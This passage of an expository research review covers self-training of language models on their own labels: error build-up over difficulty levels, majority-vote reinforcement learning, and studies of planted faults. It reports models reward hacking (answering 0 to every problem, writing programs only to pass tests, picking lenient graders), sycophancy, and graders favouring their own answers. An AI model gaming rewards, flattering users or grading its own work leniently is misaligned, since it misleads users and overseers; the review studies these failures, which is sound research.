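A small systematic error rate can add up over many levels. Suppose that a model starts out right on 1,000 kinds of problem. At each level it picks up a lasting error on 2% of the kinds that it still gets right. After 20 levels, the share it gets wrong is

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%.$$

At 5.9% per level, the rate that slipped past the checker in the earlier example, the result would be 70%.

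Now suppose that 2% of single answers are wrong at random, and that the label at each level is the majority of five fresh answers. Even if all wrong answers match, three or more of the five are wrong in about one vote in 13,000. The chance that a given kind of problem gets a wrong label at any of the 20 levels is 0.16%. Voting works here because the errors at each level are new and independent, and the vote removes almost all of them before they reach the training data.

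The 33% depends on several assumptions. Each level has to add errors on new kinds of problem, at a constant rate, and nothing may repair the old ones. Changing these assumptions gives very different results:

| What happens at each level | Wrong after 5 levels | Wrong after 20 levels |
|---|---|---|
| New lasting errors on 2% of the kinds still right | 10% | 33% |
| The same 2% of kinds are wrong every time | 2% | 2% |
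| New errors as in the first row, but training repairs 10% of the old ones | 8% | 15% |
| New errors start at 2% and increase by 1 point for every 10% already wrong | 12% | 62% |
| Random errors in 2% of answers, majority of five | 0.04% | 0.16% |

The second row shows a single misconception with a fixed scope, which neither disappears nor spreads. The third row includes the correction that retraining can produce when most similar examples have correct labels. The error rate then settles at $0.02/(0.02+0.10)$, or 17%, however long the ladder is. In the fourth row, existing errors cause new ones, a process called error avalanching.

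The arithmetic experiments fit different rows depending on the filter. Without a filter, addition collapsed, as in an avalanche. With a vote and a length filter, Lee and colleagues kept multiplication nearly perfect through 31 rounds. If each round had introduced lasting errors in 2% of the cases still correct, 47% of cases would have been wrong by the end. New errors must have been far rarer than that, or later training must have repaired most of them. But arithmetic may be unusually favourable, because one short procedure works for numbers of any length.

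### Beyond arithmetic

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on ordinary language models, using logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. The solver has to work out which kind each person is, and puzzles with more people are harder. A model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. It then trained to prefer the solutions it had mostly judged correct over those it had mostly judged wrong.

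They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. Another copy went through the same two stages with gold labels:

| People in the puzzle | Before training | Own labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 62.0% | 76.2% | 84.2% |
| 4–5 | 31.1% | 49.7% | 60.2% |
| 6–8 (not in training) | 10.3% | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| All | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% |

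Training on the model's own labels produced about 62% of the improvement that training on gold labels did. The share was nearly the same at each level of difficulty, from 64% on the easier puzzles to 58% on the hardest. The model also got most of the hardest puzzles wrong after training on gold labels for the easier ones, so wrong labels explain only part of its trouble with the hardest puzzles.

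Model size made a large difference. A 1-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing, while a 12-billion-parameter model that criticised and revised its own solutions reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one round of training with gold labels. Qi and colleagues did not train a larger model, so the gap might disappear for stronger models on puzzles like these.

In a sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, the small model at first accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so 45% of the solutions it accepted were wrong. The simple formula, which assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer, would have given 30%. After one round of training, the model accepted 31 correct solutions and 9 wrong ones, which cut the wrong share to 23%. The sample is small, but it shows that a blind spot can shrink during self-training.

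Each further round on the easiest puzzles helped less, with average accuracy rising from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. Over these three rounds, the share of puzzles the model solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. Training mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already find. A round with gold labels after one round of self-training raised accuracy to 53.2%, so self-training had not made the remaining mistakes permanent.

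Labels can become more or less accurate as a loop continues. In *VisPlay* (2025), a system that writes and answers its own questions about images, the estimated accuracy of the labels fell from 72% to 61% as the questions became harder. The model still improved from 44% to 49% on the first round's questions. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that label accuracy rose over three rounds even though the selected problems became harder. A plausible explanation is that label accuracy rises when the model improves faster than the problems get harder, and falls when it doesn't. Accuracy also depends on how the labels are produced. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), 94.4% of labels were correct when programs computed them from a checked description of the image, compared with 76.4% for majority voting.

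Rising average accuracy can hide losses. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a model trained for three rounds on labels from its own majority vote. On one set of problems, its accuracy rose from 55.0% to 60.5% after two rounds, then fell to 59.0% after the third. Meanwhile, the number of problems on which training had corrupted its answers rose from 33 to 59 to 88. Some of this damage seems to come from repeated training itself rather than from false majorities, because STaR, which keeps only solutions whose final answer matches a gold label, corrupted answers to even more problems, 106 by the third round.

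A correct final answer can also hide faulty reasoning, which even a gold answer key would not catch. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes how a model can reach the right answer through a lucky mistake, train on that solution and learn the bad reasoning. Such errors build up over several rounds, and the paper proposes checking the reasoning before keeping a solution.

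All these loops assume that learning one level helps with the next. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues tested this with gold labels in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025). They ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, and split each dataset into ten difficulty levels. Then they trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less as the gap grew, and it sometimes left models worse than before.

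This supports taking small steps, as in the arithmetic experiments, but it does not show that training a model on one level after another would fail. Kordi and colleagues never tried that, and each level contained only about 75 to 1,200 questions, which may be too few to teach much.

The number of digits is an obvious measure of difficulty in arithmetic, but their ranking shows that elsewhere the questions people find hard are often not the ones models find hard. School grade and expert ratings had little relation to the models' results. The number of reasoning steps correlated moderately with difficulty in one mathematics dataset (0.49) but had no useful relation to it in another (−0.08). A series of problems that gets steadily harder for people may therefore contain large jumps in difficulty for a model, and the model's labels are likely to be worst just after a jump.

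## Does reinforcement learning on a model's own majority vote entrench its mistakes?

In most of the loops described so far, a model labelled a batch of problems and then trained for a whole round on the labels that survived filtering. Reinforcement learning can shorten that cycle to a single training step by using the majority vote as a reward. Several groups have seen models trained this way collapse, but there is also good evidence that wrong votes barely change the direction in which training moves a model.

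### How a vote becomes a reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by repeating four steps:

1. The model solves 16 problems, 32 times each.
2. For each problem, a program finds the most frequent final answer.
3. Every solution that ends in that answer earns a reward of 1, and every other solution earns 0.
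4. One update to the weights makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The updated model then solves the next 16 problems, so the votes change along with the weights.

The average in the last step covers only solutions to the same problem. Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions share one wrong answer and the other 12 are correct. The average reward is 20/32, or 0.625. The wrong solutions score 0.375 above the average and the correct ones score 0.625 below it, so the update pushes the model towards the wrong answer. If all 32 solutions agree, they all score the average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

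Majority-vote training therefore does not directly reinforce a self-consistent error. Gold labels would not directly correct it either, because none of the samples contains the right answer. The direct harm comes from questions where the model usually gives the same wrong answer but sometimes the right one.

### The case for entrenchment

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, turned this worry into a theorem. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Their analysis follows a single problem on which the winning answer has probability $p$. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the current model. If training on one vote ran until it could improve no further, the new probability would be

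$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\lambda}}{p\,e^{1/\lambda}+(1-p)}.$$

This multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda=1$, an answer that starts with 40% of the votes would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real training step makes only part of this change, so the share rises more slowly. According to the theorem, if the same answer keeps winning and its share keeps growing, the share approaches 100%. The formula is the same whether the winning answer is right or wrong.

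He and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time. They rewarded the model's confidence instead of using a vote, but their theory predicts the same sharpening. With randomness switched off, the model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model's confidence in its answer rose, but whether the answer was correct did not change.

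This is entrenchment, but it doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. If the model converges on the original majority answer to every question, a single sample becomes as accurate as the original vote. In the thousand-question example, that would raise single-sample accuracy from 64% to about 88% but make the 100 misconceptions permanent. Entrenchment alone therefore can't explain why many models end up far worse than they started.

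### When the model answers 0 to everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained models on three sets of competition-style problems. Early on, the model trained on its own majority vote improved about as fast as one trained on gold labels, and its accuracy on held-out problems roughly doubled at its peak. On DAPO, a difficult set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what training on gold labels eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed while agreement among the model's answers jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model produced incoherent text and gave 1 as the final answer to every problem.

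In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving 0 as its final answer to every question. For a problem about a sugar solution, its working reached the correct mass of 68.4 grams, but its final answer was still 0. Because all the samples agreed, they all earned the full reward.

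The model had just worked out the right answer, so it clearly did not hold a misconception about sugar. The reward depends only on whether solutions to the same problem agree, so a model that always answers 0 gets the maximum reward on every problem without solving any of them, which researchers call reward hacking.

Entrenchment leaves the labels as accurate as they were at the start, because each question keeps its original majority answer, whereas reward hacking replaces many different majority answers with a single one, and label accuracy falls towards zero. Reward hacking is also much easier to notice. Anyone who reads the outputs will see that the model answers every question with 0, but when the model has settled on a plausible wrong answer, the outputs look just as they would if it had settled on the right one.

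In some runs, agreement rises faster than accuracy without any collapse. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 problems. The winning answers' share of the votes grew much faster than it did with gold labels, and accuracy levelled off once that share neared its maximum, at around step 125. This fits entrenchment, because a problem on which all the samples agree no longer affects training. Training on the majority vote still raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%. Training on gold labels reached 62.7%, but those labels were the answers to the test problems, so memorisation may account for much of the difference.

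Yu, Su and colleagues (*RESTRAIN*, 2025) saw a much faster collapse when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 problems from DAPO. Accuracy on one mathematics benchmark rose at first, then fell sharply after about 50 steps. Across six benchmarks, the model scored 38.0% before training, 42.2% after training on majority votes and 51.4% after training on gold labels, so majority votes achieved only 31% of the gain from gold labels.

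Yu and colleagues' method reached 51.0% without using gold labels, and its training did not collapse. It spreads the reward over all the model's answers, giving more weight to frequent ones. It also penalises every solution to a problem when no answer gets enough votes, and gives less weight to problems on which the original model was unsure. When they rewarded only the most common answer but kept the penalty and the weighting of problems, the score fell to 37.5%, slightly below the original model's.

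### Confidence as a reward

Other methods reward the model's confidence directly, without a vote. He and colleagues compared four of these with voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

One of these methods rewards the probability of the whole solution, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the probability of a 10-word solution is 35%, but that of a 100-word solution is less than 0.003%. The model therefore learned to write very short solutions. Two other methods reward low average uncertainty per word. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model learned to repeat itself.

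The fourth reward, self-certainty, measures how far each next-word prediction is from treating every word as equally likely. It degraded about as slowly as voting. But Rahman and colleagues found that it collapsed in every setting they tried, whereas voting helped the models that had extra mathematical training. The ranking of these rewards therefore seems to depend on the model and the training settings.

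Careful tuning mostly delayed the decline. He et al. adjusted the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Even with their most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

### What decides which failure occurs

He et al. attribute most of the difference to the starting model. Training works for longer when the model's confident answers are usually right. For a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had already learned from another model's reasoning, more than 80% of rewards were correct throughout training. For the corresponding base model, almost none were correct by step 200.

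Stability also depends on the number of training problems. In 600-step runs, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but ended in reward hacking with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest a reason, based on their own stable run on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On a small set, the model soon settles on one answer per problem, and the updates shrink toward zero. A large set still has problems on which the model's samples disagree, and giving a fixed answer such as 0 to all of them would earn the full reward.

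A small training set prevents reward hacking but not entrenchment. He et al. showed this by training a Qwen model on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong. After 100 steps, all the labels were wrong and the model's samples increasingly agreed on them. Yet the model had improved on two sets of competition problems that it had not trained on. The labels may have contributed little to this improvement, since Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

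Shafayat and colleagues also found ways to avoid the collapse on large datasets. Training only on the third of DAPO with the highest agreement prevented it for at least three passes through the data. Taking all the votes from a frozen copy of the original model also worked, because those labels don't change during training, so answering 0 to everything earns almost no reward. Stopping early worked too, using gold labels for just 1% of the problems to find peak performance.

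### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The theorem applies to each problem in isolation, but a training step combines many problems into one update to shared weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this makes most wrong votes harmless. A problem's gradient is the change to the weights computed from its own rewards, and the update is the sum of these gradients. In batches of 64 to 128 problems on two Qwen3 models, nearly all of the change in the model's output on a problem came from the other problems in the batch, and less than 0.4% came from the problem's own gradient.

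The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems on which a wrong answer won the vote but some samples were right. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these problems.

To see what the wrong votes do to the update, they compare it with the one that gold labels would produce from the same solutions:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp.$$

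The shrinkage, $\beta$, is the fraction of the gold update that is lost under voting. The remainder, $E_\perp$, is the misdirection, which is perpendicular to the gold update. Shrinkage acts roughly like a lower learning rate, while misdirection moves the model in a direction that gold labels would not.

Errors build up much faster when they push the model in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes in one direction add up to 100 times one push, but in unrelated directions they mostly cancel and add up to only about 10 times one push.

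Wilson and colleagues' Proposition 2 makes this precise. Suppose that a batch has $B$ problems and a wrong answer wins the vote on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. Let $s_e$ be the typical size of the resulting errors at right angles to the gold update, and let $\rho_e$ be their coherence, the average alignment between pairs of them. Let $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ be the same quantities for the gold gradients. The size of the misdirection relative to the gold update, $R_\perp$, is then given by

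$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

If the errors are unrelated, $\rho_e=0$ and the misdirection vanishes in large batches, however common the errors are. If $\rho_e$ is positive, the misdirection never falls below a floor in large batches:

$$R_\perp\to\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}.$$

The algebra is the same as for correlated votes, where a shared component also limits what larger numbers can achieve.

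As an illustration, suppose that 30% of the votes are wrong, that each error is as large as a typical gold gradient, and that the gold gradients have an average alignment of 0.02, close to the measured value. Without shrinkage, the angle between the vote update and the gold update would be:

| Coherence of the errors | 16 problems per batch | 256 problems | 25,600 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26° | 13° | 1° |
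| 0.02 | 26° | 19° | 17° |
| 0.1 | 29° | 33° | 34° |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the measured coherence of the voting errors was 0.0002 to 0.0004. This is about what a purely random reward produces, and 30 to 60 times lower than that of the gold gradients.

### Random flips, shared rules and votes

Even two gold updates differ if they come from different problems, so comparing updates directly would understate how well voting does. Wilson and colleagues split the problems into halves and measured the cosine between updates from opposite halves. A cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it was 0.842 between two gold updates, 0.831 between two vote updates, and 0.834 between a vote update and a gold one. The corrected alignment is

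$$\frac{0.834}{\sqrt{0.842\times0.831}}=0.997.$$

This estimates how closely the two updates would match with unlimited problems. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. For majority voting, the estimate differed from 1 by no more than the margin of error in all five Qwen and Llama models.

They then scored the same solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base with other rewards:

| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Alignment with the gold update |
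|---|---|---|
| Gold, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold, 10% flipped by a length rule | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Gold, 20% flipped by a length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold, 30% flipped by a length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen sample | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.902 |
| Separate model trained to rate answers | – | 0.982 |
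| Length of the solution | – | −0.415 |

Flipping 20% of the rewards at random shrinks the expected update by 40% but leaves it pointing in the gold direction. The shrinkage comes from the factor $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of rewards flipped. The same factor appears in Angluin and Laird's result on random label noise. The length rule marks the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. When it flips 20% of the rewards, the update loses most of its alignment with the gold direction.

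Majority voting had fewer wrong rewards than the 20% flips, so the fairest comparison is with the 10% length rule, which had a similar error rate. Alignment was 0.997 for voting but 0.773 for the length rule.

In the proposition, the coherence of the errors determines whether there is a floor, and their number and size determine how high it is. Wilson and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that coherence matters and the error rate does not. Among the length rules, more flips do much more damage. The errors of the separate rating model were also about as coherent as those of the length rules, yet its alignment was 0.982.

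Confidence rewards do worse because they favour the same style of solution on every problem. The alignment of self-certainty also ranged from 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B to at least 0.95 for Qwen3-4B-Base. Much of the shortfall for Qwen2.5-7B came from differences in solution length.

A model can therefore have many misconceptions that do little harm to the shared update. Suppose it usually says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and usually gives the wrong date for some treaty. Rewarding both answers makes each more likely, but the two changes to the weights have little in common. Correct solutions presumably share more, such as careful working, and the changes that reinforce those shared habits add up across the batch. The payroll clerk's overtime rule would behave more like the length rule, because every timesheet with overtime would push the model towards the same mistake. Wilson and colleagues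 expect voting to fail when many problems share a misconception, but they didn't test this.

An experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports the claim that unrelated errors do little harm. They replaced the gold labels on some training problems with the model's own most common wrong answers. In most settings, replacing 30% of the labels did little damage, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% replaced. Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, did worse once half the labels were wrong. The labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the model could not earn rewards by making its answers agree with one another.

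### Can both sets of results be right?

Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems for only 26 steps, using either majority votes or gold labels. Vote training repaired some mistakes and reinforced others. Of 66 difficult held-out problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority by step 20. Chance variation between samples would account for about five. But on the training problems, wrong answers received a growing share of the votes. The gap between the average vote reward and the model's true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, but hardly changed in the gold run.

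How close vote training comes to gold training also depends on the measure. On MATH-500, vote training raised the accuracy of a single sample by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for gold training. The accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with vote training and to 0.845 with gold training. Vote training thus achieved about 90% of the gold gain on single answers but only about a quarter of it on majority answers. This is roughly what He and colleagues' theorem would predict, because vote training mainly makes single answers match the answer the model's majority vote would already have given.

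Nobody has fully explained why training on gold labels ends ahead when the updates point in almost the same direction at each step. Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't close the gap. Small errors could add up over many steps. Wilson and colleagues tested this over nine steps and found that the total error grew in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power 0.59. Errors in unrelated directions would have given an exponent of about 0.54 with these data, so the actual errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk.

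But the total gold gradient grew faster, with an exponent of 0.76. If both trends continued, the error would keep shrinking relative to the gold gradient, and the model would never collapse. Other models trained on votes do collapse, so the errors must change later in training.

The all-zero answer is one form that change can take. At first, the wrong labels differ from problem to problem, so their effects mostly cancel. Once 0 begins to win votes on unrelated problems, the wrong labels all push the model towards the same behaviour, and the errors become about as coherent as possible. Wilson and colleagues' criterion then predicts failure, but it doesn't predict when the change will begin, and they didn't follow a run that far. Yu and colleagues saw Qwen3-4B-Base collapse after about 50 steps, roughly twice the length of Wilson and colleagues' run, though with different training data. The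 model's outputs became sharply more random after step 15 of the vote-trained run. This could be an early sign of the collapse into incoherent text that Shafayat and colleagues saw, but Wilson and colleagues did not analyse it.

The two accounts also seem to conflict on repeated problems. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when training returns to the same problems, and recommend fresh and varied ones. In He and colleagues' experiments, the runs that repeated their problems most were the stable ones. The run on 32 problems stayed stable through 600 passes over its data, while the run on the largest set, 16,384 problems, collapsed after little more than one pass. One possible explanation is that each repeated error becomes entrenched and then stops affecting the updates because all the samples agree.

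Labels from a frozen model involve a similar trade-off. They prevented the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, but Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps these labels gave only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for fresh votes. In Yu and colleagues' tests, models trained on frozen labels scored 43.1%, barely better than the 42.2% for models trained on fresh votes.

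## Do agreement checks entrench a model's values and biases?

The voting experiments used problems with right answers. But faults such as flattering a user or gaming a test may meet the model's own standard, as with the praise for a bad business plan.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how agreement checks affect such faults. They first trained models to misbehave in known ways, creating "model organisms". Each organism then labelled new prompts under some kind of agreement check, was trained on the results and was tested again for its fault. They used five open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, with four faults per model and five random seeds per fault. They also used two 70-billion-parameter models with one seed per fault, for a total of 108 organisms.

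### Four planted faults

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The organisms learned it from examples such as programs written only to pass known tests, and the evaluation gave them other chances to cheat, such as choosing a lenient grader. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on something narrow. In this case, the training data was subtly risky financial advice, and the evaluation used open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

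For sycophancy, the organisms saw about 20 examples in which a user correctly stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The test was whether they also confirmed wrong answers. For spurious correlations, or misleading shortcuts, the restaurant reviews in the training data mentioned ambiance only when they were positive, and the test reviews reversed that link.

Africa and Mani compared seven methods of consistency training, their term for training a model to agree with itself. Five of them produce bootstrapped labels:

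- Self-Confidence draws three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability.
- Diverse-Decoding generates three answers in different ways, and a separate ranking model chooses one.
- Multi-View Consistency keeps an answer only if it matches the model's step-by-step answer or its answer in a structured format.
- Self-Refinement has the model rewrite its own draft.
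- Self-Rewarding has the model score its answer from 0 to 5 and adds the score to the label.

The other two train the model to treat a prompt with a misleading cue the same way as the prompt without it. One matches the model's output across the two prompts, and the other matches its internal activations.

| Fault | Runs in which it decreased (all seven methods) | Average change, five labelling methods | Average change, single unselected output |
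|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 (63%) | −9.1 points | −7.1 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 (72%) | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 86 of 173 (50%) | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 (25%) | +4.2 | −0.7 |

The run counts come from the paper's table of totals by fault, which adds up to 682 runs. The paper's text gives 602, apparently because it includes 80 runs for the two cue-based methods combined, while the table includes 80 for each. The average changes cover only models with up to 20 billion parameters.

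Sycophancy clearly behaved differently from the other faults. But runs that left a fault unchanged count as failures to reduce it, so sycophancy did not necessarily rise in the other 75%. The runs also reuse the same few models, so they are weaker evidence than 174 independent trials would be.

The cue-based methods had the largest effects. They cut reward hacking by 55 and 49 points, but raised sycophancy by 19 and 10. They may also have damaged the models. On MMLU, a general test with four options per question, the models scored 28% and 26% after these methods, compared with about 52% after the other five. A model that does little better than guessing may stop cheating because it can no longer carry out the task. (Another table in the paper gives much lower MMLU scores for the labelling methods too, so the size of this gap is uncertain.)

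### Does choosing the best-scoring answer spread the fault?

Suppose a model writes $k$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score $S$. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ has a given fault. Africa and Mani (Proposition 3.2) show that if $\eta(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises, the chosen answer has the fault at least as often as a random one, and increasing $k$ never lowers that rate. If $\eta(s)$ never rises, the chosen answer has the fault at most as often as a random one, and increasing $k$ never raises the rate.

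The proof rests on the fact that the best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score:

$$P(S_{\max}\le t)=P(S\le t)^k\le P(S\le t).$$

The chosen answer shows the fault with probability $\mathbb E[\eta(S_{\max})]$, so selection makes the fault more common if $\eta$ rises with the score and less common if it falls. Suppose the fault rate rises evenly from 40% among the lowest-scoring answers to 60% among the highest. A random answer shows the fault 50% of the time, the highest-scoring of three 55%, and the highest-scoring of 16 about 59%. A model that is most confident when it agrees with the user would fit this pattern.

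Africa and Mani found a mostly flat relation between score and fault rate. In most cases, the fault rate differed by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores. If it changed evenly by 9 points over that range, choosing the best of three answers would change the rate by only about 2 points, yet Diverse-Decoding cut reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points. Choosing among answers therefore seems too weak to explain the larger changes. However, the proposition describes the labels, and training could magnify a small difference in them.

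Results without any choice among candidates support the same conclusion. Africa and Mani varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A single candidate reduced reward hacking the most with two of the three methods they tried, and nearly the most with the third.

Africa and Mani also ran a control without scoring or filtering. They trained four models on a single self-generated answer to each prompt, sampled without randomness. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, while sycophancy hardly changed on average. They conclude that training on self-generated text is enough to weaken the first two faults, and that scoring and selection drive the rise in sycophancy.

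The evidence for the effect on sycophancy is weaker. Sycophancy fell in 30% of the control runs, compared with 12% to 42% for the five labelling methods, so only the averages set the control apart. When models and seeds were matched, only Multi-View Consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did (by 7.2 points, p = 0.042). The control also used no randomness, while most of the other methods sampled their answers.

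The rise in sycophancy may also have a cause other than selection. Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding raised sycophancy the most, by 7.8 and 6.0 points, and neither chooses among candidates. Diverse-Decoding does, and it lowered sycophancy by 1.7 points. In both of the worst methods, the model reviews its own answer. But self-review can't be the only cause, because sycophancy also rose by 1.5 points when an independent reward model picked the best answer.

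It is also unclear why self-generated text weakens a fault. If the labels were plain samples from the model, training on them would have no average effect at first, because

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=0.$$

Some of the change must therefore come from how the labels differ from plain samples, or from chance effects that build up over many steps. One difference is that the sampling favours common answers, but the organisms already reward hacked about 76% of the time, so this should have made reward hacking more common. Perhaps almost any further training easily removes a fault that a short round of training has just introduced.

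Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is one simple, stable behavior, while reward hacking takes many forms. In their experiments, sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. Labels from an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model also differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. That comparison measures how similar the two models are, so it is only indirect evidence of how consistent either model is with itself.

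### How far do these results reach?

Nearly all the average rise in sycophancy seems to come from one model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no training to follow instructions. Its sycophancy rose by 19.8 points. Since it accounts for about a fifth of the runs, the other four models must have averaged a rise of less than half a point. In the instruction-tuned version, the average change was −0.2 points. This is reassuring because most people use instruction-tuned models, although developers may apply agreement checks before instruction tuning.

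Planted faults may also behave differently from natural ones. In earlier work by others, the same cue-based methods reduced sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani explain that an ordinary model's answer without the cue is usually sound, so copying it helps. They contrast this with their organisms, which were often sycophantic even without the cue, so the methods could copy sycophancy from one kind of prompt to another. But the starting behaviour alone does not determine the outcome, because the same methods reduced reward hacking, which was also the organisms' usual behaviour.

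The type of fault doesn't determine whether it rises or falls either. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking fell in none of the 10 runs and rose by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all 10. These results are more a warning than evidence of a trend, because the runs used two closely related models and one seed.

For several of the tests, another language model decided whether an answer showed the fault. Emergent misalignment fell by an average of 1.6 points when only the worst answers counted and 6.7 points when borderline ones did too, so the training mostly removed mild cases. The models also became slightly more willing to help with harmful requests. Their average score on the StrongREJECT benchmark, where 0 is safest, rose from 0.003 to 0.113.

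Africa and Mani didn't test deliberate deception, but they expect it to be coherent and goal-directed, so on their account it would probably survive, as sycophancy did.

Repeated rounds of training on model output do not usually strengthen a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, and trained each new generation on the previous one's output. Traits mostly held steady or faded. When the models wrote documents instead of chat replies, the trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs.

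Preference training gave a different result. Each round trained the model to prefer its latest answers to the original model's, and its weights carried over between rounds. Traits such as superstitious optimism then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. Starting each round from the original weights mostly prevented this. The design favours growth because the newer answer is always marked as better, but a grader that favours a model's current habits could have a similar effect.

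### Graders that favour their own answers

Researchers can tell whether a grader unfairly favours its own work only if they know the right grade. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test. They divided the rate at which a model wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

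On the coding tests, GPT-5's ratio was 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in comparisons of code of similar difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8, and several models were close to 1. On a set of simpler instructions, such as "no commas", most ratios were only slightly above 1. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

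GPT-5 may approve a faulty program it wrote even if it doesn't recognise the code as its own. As with the medical-image checkers, the misreading that caused the fault may also lead the model to miss it.

Newer models show the same tendency on questions without an answer key. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models placed it. All eight showed the effect, which ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

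Removing the scoring criteria left the effect at 1.26 places, and revealing the authors' names reduced it by only 0.09. The models therefore seem to be responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses. A model presumably writes what it considers a good answer and then applies the same standard when it grades. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgements, so the gap shows that a model ranks its own answers higher than other models do, but not that it is wrong.

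Some apparent self-preference is just uncertainty. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that a model often grades its own wrong answers on questions it finds hard, where it may choose almost at random. They replaced the model's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured how much less often the grader chose it. With this control, only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

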